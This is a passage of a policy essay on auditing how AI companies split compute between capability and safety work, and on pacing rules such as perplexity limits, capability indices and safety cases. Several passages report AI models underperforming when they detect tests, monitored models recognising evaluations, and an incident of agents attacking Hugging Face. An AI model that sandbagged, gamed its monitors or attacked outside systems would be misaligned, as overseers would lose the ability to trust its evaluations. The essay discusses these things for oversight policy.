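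The log would cover every job, or workload, that uses the company's compute. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip and the period in which the job ran. The other details depend on the kind of workload:

| Workload | Who ran it | Model | Data | Transcript | Feeds into training? | Links to other workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Owner | – | Code and datasets | – | – | Jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
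| Serving customers | Customer's access key or login | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | – |
| Internal use of models | Access key | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | AI R&D jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Yes | Tokens | Yes, with exceptions | – | Workloads it monitors |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The exceptions are conversations the company has agreed not to keep.

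The links matter because AI agents now start many experiments themselves. If an employee asks an agent to find out why a training run failed, and the agent launches 40 test runs, an auditor can trace all 40 back to that request.

Even a complete entry may leave the purpose of a job unclear. One made-up entry illustrating the proposal is an R&D job of 12,400 chip-hours, with a script called "evals.py" and data called "rl-envs-v2". The script's name suggests that the job tested a model, but the data's name suggests reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks that developers can use for either testing or training. An auditor would have to read the code to find out whether the job tested a model or trained one.

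### Turning the log into totals

The company would next convert its chip-hours into a common unit, such as equivalent hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. Suppose it spends 1,000 hours on capability research using a new chip, and 3,000 hours on safety research using an older chip that is a third as fast. Capability research then accounts for 25% of the raw hours but half of the computing work. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion ratios so that readers can see how much the totals depend on them.

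The company would then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work and estimate how much compute was idle. Idle compute includes spare chips, chips under repair and new equipment not yet in use. Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two versions of a disclosure, one before a slowdown and one during it, using hypothetical figures.

| Use of compute | Before the slowdown | During the slowdown |
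|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the compute moved out of capability R&D goes to customers. Safety research would fall under non-capability R&D, which still receives less than a quarter as much as customers do. An auditor who looked only for mislabelled research would therefore miss the largest exempt category. If 2% of the "other customer use" in the second column actually fed into training, the company would have underreported capability work by about one percentage point, compared with about 0.2 points if 2% of the non-capability R&D were mislabelled.

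Each disclosure, perhaps one every two weeks, would explain how the company calculated the totals and how the auditor checked them. It would also list possible mistakes, including discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error rate.

### What a sample of 30 projects can reveal

The disclosure would also describe a random sample of non-capability projects, perhaps 30. Each project's chance of selection would be proportional to the compute it uses. Suppose a company has 100 exempt projects, and one that uses 10% of the exempt compute is really capability work. If every project had the same chance in each of 30 draws, the sample would include the mislabelled project only about 26% of the time. With chances proportional to compute, this rises to about 96%.

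To see why, let *m* be the share of exempt compute that is really capability work. Each draw then has a probability of 1 − *m* of selecting an honestly labelled project. For *n* independent draws,

Probability of selecting at least one mislabelled project = 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If *m* is 10%, 30 draws give 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If *m* is 2%, they give 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

| Share of exempt compute that is mislabelled | Chance that 30 draws include some of it | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
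|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 20% | 99.9% | 14 |

Only the total share affects these probabilities, so splitting one mislabelled project into ten smaller ones would not make the sample less likely to include part of it.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise mislabelling whenever they see it. This is doubtful, because a short description such as "research on finding errors in long arguments" could fit either a safeguard or a new source of training rewards. When 10% of exempt compute is mislabelled, reviewers' chance of catching any falls from 96% to 79% if they recognise it only half the time, and to 45% if they recognise it one time in five.

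A clean sample doesn't show that the labels are accurate either. Even with perfect reviewers, a company that had mislabelled 9.5% of its exempt compute would have a one in 20 chance of producing a clean sample of 30. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance of selecting at least one mislabelled project would rise from 45% with one disclosure to 91% with four, each using a fresh sample. But a description that misleads the reviewers once will probably mislead them again.

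A sample of 30 projects is large enough for some decisions. In the earlier example of a capped company, the exemption produced more safety work than a single cap only if less than 40% of the exempt compute was mislabelled. A regulator with competent reviewers could easily tell whether that share was 10% or 60%, because the sample would contain about 3 mislabelled projects at 10% and about 18 at 60%.

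The auditor should draw the sample of projects, and only after the company has submitted its classifications. Otherwise, the company could label carefully only the projects it knows will be checked.

### What a project file should contain

To recognise mislabelling, reviewers need to know what a project was for and what happened to its results. In Dean and Larsen's log, an R&D entry would identify the owner, code and data, but unlike the entries for customer use and internal use, it would have no field for whether the results enter training. A file for each large project could supply the missing information. The table below combines items from several sources with others inferred from earlier cases.

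| Item in the file | What an auditor could check | Where the item comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, code, datasets and compute used | Whether the file matches the log | Dean and Larsen's proposal |
| The specific risk the project addresses | Whether the work suits its stated aim | The whaling judgment, by analogy |
| Planned compute, with reasons | Whether the project grew beyond its aim | The whaling judgment, by analogy |
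| Expected effect on capabilities | Whether the team foresaw a side effect | Inference: someone has to classify the work before its effects are known |
| Measured effects on safety and capabilities | Whether safety improved by more than capability predicts | Hendrycks and Mazeika's rule for choosing research |
| Who uses the results | Whether a capability team has taken them up | Inference: the designers of a new language model used findings from interpretability research |
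| Whether the results enter training | Whether the project should count as capability work | Dean and Larsen's field for customer and internal use; applying it to research is an inference |

Suppose the company that trained a model to find errors in computer code kept such a file. In it, the team listed the risk as AI agents writing faulty code that human reviewers miss. Before starting, the team expected no effect on general capabilities. In the third month, another team began using the error-finder's outputs as training rewards. A comparison of two copies of the company's coding model showed that these rewards raised its score on a programming test by 4 points.

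With this file, an auditor could accept the company's safety claim if the error-finder did catch faulty code. The auditor could also move the compute from the third month on into the capability total. Without the file, the log would show only a safety team's training jobs.

The expected effects are useful evidence only if the team writes them down before it sees the results, so the company should keep dated versions that nobody can edit later. Writing full files for every small experiment would waste researchers' time, so a regulator could require full files for the largest projects and ask for a shorter account of any smaller project in the sample.

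### Work that the records miss

Lifland says an auditor has to check both that the compute they can see is allocated as reported and that the company is not using other compute they can't see. Project files and samples help only with the first check.

Dean and Larsen are particularly worried that companies will misclassify capability work or fail to report work done on outside compute. Both can happen without explicit deception. For example, a manager may not think of a supplier's experiments as the company's own. Dean and Larsen recommend that each disclosure state that the company has done neither. They expect chief executives and boards to investigate more thoroughly if they could be punished for a false statement. An auditor could also compare the log with the company's chip purchases, electricity use and payments to suppliers, much as a financial auditor compares accounts with bank statements.

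Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around a limit. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This estimate comes from reasoning about how the measures would perform, not from a trial inside a company. A 6% error may also be too large for a strict cap. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capability work could be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported.

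Physical measurements could check part of the log without relying on the company's software. Kimpson (*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, 2026) recorded the electric current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. Kimpson treated idling and inference as the permitted work and fitted a statistical model only to the current drawn during them, so that other work would stand out. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, including when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the model detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

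The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The method also needs an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording is contaminated, the monitor can miss training without warning, so an auditor would have to supervise the recording process.

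Even a perfect monitor of this kind would only distinguish training from idling and inference. The auditor would still need the project file to tell whether a model was being trained to refuse dangerous requests or to write better code.

Cryptography could verify another part of the log. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and later prove that this model produced a given response. The paper suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules. A proof could confirm the "model" entry for a piece of internal work, but it would not show what the company did with the response.

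How soon auditors could rely on verification depends partly on whom they are checking. A United Nations brief (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future. But David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judged in the December post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools for policing a treaty were not ready. The post suggests that a treaty signed then would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites.

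Treaty verification has to work between hostile governments. The LessWrong post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* assumes opponents with the best hacking abilities in the world, and argues that coarse totals, such as the split between training and inference, provide too little information. Its author wants evidence about individual workloads, and so do Dean and Larsen. A national regulator has an easier task, because it can enter a company's offices, question its staff and take it to court.

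### METR's access to Anthropic

The closest existing arrangement to an outside audit of a frontier developer began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some, including details about compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

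*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's employee-level access to Anthropic. The METR team has company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic defined in advance, such as customers' data or details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

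In its first assessment under this access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, not how the company divided its compute. The assessment still shows what an outside team can learn and how much of that the public may see. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance faster.

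### SB 53 and AB 1

The team from METR is at Anthropic by the company's choice, but California already requires some reporting by law. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and notify the state of critical safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have powers to verify the companies' claims. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluating such claims, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to SB 53.

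Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include compute disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks. This would be quick because the frameworks already exist, but violating one carries a maximum fine of $1 million, which is small for a frontier developer. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial reports or a dedicated regulation.

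SB 53 also shows how a reporting duty can fail when it depends on a category with unclear limits. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met the threshold for reporting, even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. A duty to disclose "capability compute" could fail in the same way if the law left each company to interpret the term.

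Bauer-Kahan introduced her own bill, AB 1, on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. The state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI R&D. Companies would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them, and report critical incidents within 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, assuming lawmakers will fix its technical problems, and summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. AB 1 could still fail to take effect, because Newsweek reports that the draft federal law that threatens SB 27 could also conflict with other Californian requirements.

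| Arrangement | Status in December 2026 | Who chooses the outsiders | What it could contribute to a compute audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | In operation, voluntary | Anthropic | Access to staff and internal tools |
| SB 53 | In force | No embedded evaluators | A published framework that binds the company |
| AB 1 | Newly introduced | The state | Evaluators whom the company did not choose |
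| Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures | Proposed | Open | A detailed log and published totals |

These arrangements could complement one another. Lifland and colleagues point out that the regulator would have no power to audit SB 27's compute reports until independent verification begins. If both bills passed, AB 1's evaluators might be able to examine the records behind those reports sooner, provided their access covered compute logs as well as evidence about catastrophic risk.

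### Who can audit independently

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and banks cannot opt out of their oversight. METR's staff have no legal authority over Anthropic, and Gyges argues the company could remove them if they caused trouble. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of them.

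METR's funding is also in dispute. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits being unable to prove it. Anthropic's own criteria are that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Losing Anthropic's free access would therefore probably not threaten METR's survival, but it would make it harder for METR to do its work.

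METR has publicly criticised Anthropic despite these ties. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, METR thought a staff survey in the report was weak evidence because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

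These reviews show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but not what would happen if its findings could cost the company a great deal of money, as a finding of widespread relabelling under a cap might. State-assigned evaluators would be better protected then, but the state would have to find them, and people with the right expertise move between the same few institutions. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one is now at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and a third at the California office that AB 1 would empower to issue emergency orders.

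Staffing limits what any evaluator can check. METR told the press that it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people have 60 working days in each two-week reporting period, so they could spend two days on each of 30 sampled projects if they did nothing else. That might be enough to read the files and interview the owners, but it would leave no time to look for unreported compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, who argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A standard procedure for sampling and classification would be one such test, because a second auditor could apply it to the same log and compare results.

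### Trade secrets

A detailed account of a company's research could help its competitors. Even the totals might reveal, for example, that the company had sharply increased its research spending before a major release. Anthropic already treats information about compute as commercially sensitive, and a company might fairly object to describing 30 unpublished projects every two weeks.

An auditor could see the full log and files while the public saw only the totals, the error estimate and short descriptions. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest a way to handle what remains secret. METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them, and in its November assessment it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions can be legitimate, and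 METR (2025) found those in an earlier Anthropic report justified on balance.

If a company withholds the description of a safety project because it could help competitors build better models, the project may well advance capabilities as a side effect. A compute auditor should then ask why the project is exempt, and the company should have to answer. The explanation could be innocent, for example if the description mentions an unrelated model design in passing.

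Cotra doubts that private audits are enough in areas without settled standards. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an auditor can cleanly confirm or refute, so Cotra wants the evidence to be public. A claim that 20% of compute went to capability work is more definite, and an auditor can check much of it against a log. But classifying a doubtful project as safety or capability work is closer to the judgements that worry Cotra. Publishing anonymised accounts of the hardest cases, with the auditor's reasons, would let outside researchers see whether auditors were becoming more lenient.

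### Whistleblowers

Audits are weakest against executives who lie and against employees who conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that both risks would remain. People inside the company may be the only ones who know that a project's file is false, and they have strong reasons to keep quiet. Kahn's sources on OpenAI, for example, stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

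AB 1 would strengthen legal protection for whistleblowers. Compute records could make that protection more useful, because a researcher who could see how the company had classified a project would have something specific to report. The company could show each project's owner its label and ask the owner to confirm it. A researcher who finds a coding project labeled as safety work is unlikely to complain to the manager who labeled it, so researchers would also need a confidential way to reach the auditor.

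## Limits that avoid judging what is safety work

An auditor with a project's complete records may still have to guess whether the work counts as safety. Several proposals try to avoid that guess by limiting something easier to observe, such as who uses a company's chips or what its models can do.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe several such rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. They wrote the proposals at the AI Futures Project in about a week and call them tentative. They advise starting with the rules that are simplest to enforce and gradually moving to ones that would work better but are harder to run well.

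### Compulsory publication

One of these rules would make a company spend a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 25%, on safety work whose code and outputs it publishes, with limited exceptions. Auditors would check that the company had published everything, without having to decide whether the research was really about safety. A company could use the share for capability work, but its competitors would then get the results free. Lifland and colleagues expect this to discourage such work and to make flagrant abuse easy to notice.

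Under an ordinary exemption, the company that trained a model to find errors in computer code could call the project safety research and quietly use the error-finder to train a better programming model. Under the publication rule, its rivals could use the published code to do the same, so the company would improve its model without gaining a lead over them.

The obvious objection to publication is that it spreads capability gains. Lifland and colleagues want to slow American companies down partly so that Chinese companies have less to copy or steal, and publication would work against that. MIRI's related draft treaty instead forbids countries to publish banned research.

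The harm from publishing a discovery depends partly on who made it. If the most advanced company publishes a cheaper way to train models, rivals can catch up, which may intensify the race, but publication doesn't make the best model any better. If the company in fifth place publishes the same method, the leader can use it too, and the frontier moves faster.

This harm has to be weighed against the capability work that companies would never start because they would have to give it away. A publication rule should deter managers who can foresee what rivals would gain. It does little about side effects nobody expected, or about research a company is happy to publish. For example, it would not have stopped OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the company's researchers published and the company still profited from by being early with a popular product.

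Publication is at least practical. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed findings in 2022 on how capabilities grow with compute and data. These precedents don't show that publication is safe, since competitors could learn from both disclosures.

The objection is weaker under an international agreement, because foreign companies that read the results would be under limits too. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* responds to the AI Futures Project's plan for such an agreement between the United States and China, and its subtitle gives another reason to publish: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that".

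Exceptions that let companies withhold some work would again require a judgement about safety. A company has good reason to withhold instructions for making a pathogen, or details that would help people defeat its safeguards. But it could also claim that a new training method was too dangerous to release, and so keep a capability gain private while counting the work towards its compulsory safety share. A regulator could prevent this by not counting withheld work towards the 25%, but the most sensitive safety research would then have to compete with capability work for the rest of the company's compute.

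### A minimum share for customers

Lifland and colleagues would combine the publication rule with a minimum share of compute for serving customers, for example 70%. In that example, the two minimums would take up 95% of a company's compute and leave 5% for unpublished research. Raising the customer share to 100%, which they see as a stopgap, would amount to a temporary pause, because the company could sell access to its existing models but not train new ones.

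The table shows how these rules could affect the company from the earlier examples, which has 100 units of compute. As before, its speed is proportional to its capability compute.

| Rule | Capability compute | Safety compute | Months per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| 70% for customers, all research cut in proportion | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| 70% for customers, safety research dropped | 30 | 0 | 8 |
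| 70% for customers, 25% published, all published work is safety research | 5 | 25 | 48 |
| 70% for customers, 25% published, half the published work is capability research | 17.5 | 12.5 | 13.7 |

A customer minimum alone doesn't protect safety research, which a company under commercial pressure might cut first. With minimums for both customers and safety research, a new generation of models takes anywhere from 14 months to four years, depending on whether publication deters capability work. Auditors would report full compliance either way, so the government would have to watch the models themselves to find out whether publication was deterring it.

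To meet the customer minimum, a company also needs enough customers. A company without them would have to leave chips unused or cut its prices, which would widen access to AI. In Dean and Larsen's example of a disclosure, 7% of compute is idle, which is more than the 5% the two minimums leave unallocated. The minimums would therefore have to apply only to compute in use. Like SB 27's cap, the minimums are percentages, so a company that doubled its compute could double its research.

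A minimum of 100% would stop a company's safety team from running experiments, or even from testing an existing model for a newly discovered danger. Outside researchers could still buy access and study the model as customers. So could an AI research startup that shared its findings with the company.

The customer minimum depends on separating customers' use of a model from the company's own use. The split between training and inference, which the United Nations brief describes as verifiable, is not enough for this, because a chip may do much the same work whether a model is answering a hospital's question or planning the company's next experiment. Auditors would need account records to tell the two uses apart, and they would have to check whether customers' conversations ended up in training data.

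A company could still benefit from the safety label here. Filters that block dangerous requests are plausibly part of serving customers, so a regulator might let them count towards the 70%. The company could then try to count research on better filters too, and eventually research on models that judge answers of any kind.

### A capability index

A government could measure how capable AI models become instead of limiting the compute that goes into research. Lifland and colleagues suggest using a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from many benchmarks, with some private tests added to make it harder to game. In their plan, the government would use the score to adjust the compute minimums, not as a limit in itself. If models improved too quickly, companies would have to move more compute to customers and published work.

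This addresses the gap in the table above. Capability work that a company labels as safety work should still raise the score eventually. The score can show that the rule isn't slowing progress as intended, though not which project was mislabelled.

Companies usually want high scores to advertise their models, but a capability limit also gives a company near it a reason to want low ones. The company might submit a weaker version for testing, or train a model to do badly on questions that look like a test. Lifland and colleagues would let outside evaluators test internal models, which makes it harder to submit a weaker version but does not stop a model from performing worse when it detects a test.

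### Perplexity as a common limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data and requires no exam questions. He argues that the methods for building modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data.

A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives the standard formula. For a text of *t* tokens,

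Log-perplexity = −(1/*t*) × Σ log *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of this figure, and researchers also call the log version the loss. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 50%, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower figures are better.

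Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

A limit on perplexity would apply whatever a company said its research was for. It would also cover efficiency gains that a compute cap misses. If a few mislabelled experiments reveal a more efficient way to pre-train models, the company can reach a lower perplexity while staying under its compute cap. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone for this reason.

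The limits would have to be ready soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on some of its own code that it kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window of 0.02 at the older rate and about seven weeks at the newer one.

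### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit.

The most serious problem with a limit on loss is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

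Anthropic competes with OpenAI and created the capability measure, but OpenAI's data also support the point. Mowshowitz notes that the graph shows little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and would hardly have counted toward a loss limit.

Kaplan's next objection is that companies could easily worsen a model's log-perplexity without weakening the model. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, for a log-perplexity of 0.11. If the company spreads the model's probabilities more evenly, so that correct tokens get 60%, the log-perplexity rises to 0.51, but the model's first choice is the same every time. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses the underlying weakness, which is that perplexity depends on confidence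 as well as accuracy and so does not always favour the more accurate model. An auditor could undo an adjustment this crude, but changes made during training might be much harder to find.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that a company could surely raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberately sabotaging performance on a known dataset would be trivial, but thought perplexity was harder to game than most other plausible measures.

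The post is about a different difficulty, which is that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100, but one divides it into 125 tokens and the other into 160. Their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63, so the second model appears much closer to a limit. Dividing by words instead gives both a loss of 1. Taylor and McCoy developed a correction of this general kind in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* and tried it on 19 models. OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that the difference was not hard to adjust for. The problem looks more like a nuisance for regulators than a reason to reject the measure.

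Kaplan also worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A loss limit might therefore slow AI development somewhat while making the models that companies build less safe.

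These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had also mentioned "other measurements." Kaplan wants to add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, so the two proposals are closer than the exchange suggests.

Both still require someone to decide when to lift a limit, and safety claims can affect that decision. A company that wants to go further has to show that people can monitor its models well enough. It might present a new monitoring tool with excellent benchmark results. If those results mostly reflect the monitor's general capability, or if the monitored models recognised the tests, the company would pass the milestone without the improvement in oversight it was meant to guarantee. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

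Stein-Perlman also objects to limits on models in general, because a company held at the limit can keep accumulating better training methods. Lifland gave the same reason for slowing software research.

### Limits on the age of models

Lifland and colleagues also suggest limiting which models a company may use to automate AI research. Their best guess is to allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. An auditor would check when a model finished training, which is far easier than measuring its capabilities. They recommend choosing either this rule or the compute minimums, not both.

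Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests such a period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has committed to try 14 days, which would delay full automation by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout. In the same modelling, delaying a pre-training run by six weeks while research continues would delay full automation by only two or three days. Lifland thinks this last figure is slightly too low and calls the estimates for the longer waiting period highly uncertain, but the comparison suggests that restricting how companies use new models can matter more than briefly postponing them.

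The purpose of the work matters again if the rule lets companies use new models for safety research, as SB 27 would. Amodei's version would bar companies from using new models to enhance the capabilities of future ones, so a company could still gain by describing a capability experiment as alignment research. A rule that covered all AI research would remove that incentive, but safety researchers would have to work with older models.

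### Approval by safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. If a government required one for approval, a company would have to convince outside auditors that its model would not cause harm or escape human control. A company that failed would have to halt development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. This rule would replace many small judgements about which projects are safety work with one large judgement about whether a model is safe.

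Westover expects this scheme to produce "a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture", mainly because nobody now knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model that could be dangerous is safe. Without clear standards, auditors could also favour one company over another for reasons unrelated to safety.

Westover argues that reviewing each release would not be enough, even if every review were correct. Thieves could steal a company's training methods before it built a model dangerous enough to fail review. A company that waits until danger is close may also be unable to stop in time, and a sudden halt would leave governments little time to negotiate. The reviews might also discourage companies from running tests that could expose misbehavior, since misbehavior would make a model harder to get approved. Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise recommends that regulators look at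 all of a developer's activities, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets, and not only its models.

Supporters of safety cases can reply that every other rule limits a stand-in for danger. Lifland and colleagues considered an enforced limit on risk the ideal regime if governments could run it well. Unlike compute minimums, it would give a company an incentive to adopt a safer training method, even one ten times less efficient, and to build a strong safety case, which would allow it to advance.

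Amodei's principles would address part of the complaint about timing. Companies would assess the risks, including security risks, each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and the government could block either step. Licensed testers and evaluators working inside the companies would check the assessments. Lifland thinks such a system would unavoidably involve contested judgements, but still supports giving the government the power to block these steps, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh their own risks.

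One direct answer to the complaint about evidence is that a lack of evidence should count against the company. If nobody can make a convincing case, auditors who take the rule seriously should refuse approval, and development should stop. This is a good argument in principle, but auditors would have to keep refusing the richest companies in the industry, perhaps for years, and would need legal power to enforce a refusal. Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them.

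The threshold would matter as much as the auditors. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a company that must keep existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, below 1% a month. A company at that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11%, and five such companies would run a combined risk of about 45% if their risks were independent. The rule would also work only if auditors could tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 3%, and nobody has shown that they can.

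Westover's objection is therefore convincing against relying on safety cases alone, at least for now, but less so against combining them with another limit. Westover also wants risk assessment to inform the pace of development, and would start with a stopgap such as a six-month delay before companies can use new models for AI research.

### Comparing the rules

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try pacing soon and warns that policymakers will choose a flawed mechanism if nobody has developed a better one. He argues that people must first distinguish the types of pacing, because critics now attack things that supporters don't want.

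The rules above fall into three types. Input limits restrict the resources a company puts into research. Speed limits restrict how fast capabilities advance or how soon a company can use them for research. Safety gates hold a model back until someone accepts that it is safe.

Input limits are easy to game because the company decides how to classify its compute and can look for ways to achieve more with what remains. Speed limits depend less on how work is labeled, but a company may be able to hide a capability or leave it out of the measurement. Safety gates depend most on whether safety claims are true. Pachocki's proposal works as a speed limit until a company reaches the line and as a safety gate after that.

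Combining an input limit with a capability index would cover some of the weaknesses of each. A company that relabelled its research would still have to explain why its models were improving so quickly, and one that hid its models' abilities would still have limited compute for building the next ones.

| Rule | Type | What someone must measure | How a false safety claim could still matter |
|---|---|---|---|
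| Compulsory publication | Input limit | Share of compute whose code and outputs are public | The company withholds a capability gain by calling it too dangerous to publish |
| Minimum share for customers | Input limit | Who used the compute, and whether the results fed into training | The company counts research on safeguards as part of serving customers |
| Capability index | Speed limit | Scores of the strongest internal models | The company wins an exception for a model it describes as a safety tool |
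| Perplexity limit | Speed limit, then safety gate | Loss on a shared text, adjusted for differences in tokens | The company presents a weak monitoring method as the milestone that lifts the limit |
| Waiting period | Speed limit | A model's age and whether the company uses it for AI research | The company uses a new model for capability research under a safety exception |
| Safety case | Safety gate | The risk from a model in a given use | Auditors accept a weak argument, and the company continues with official approval |
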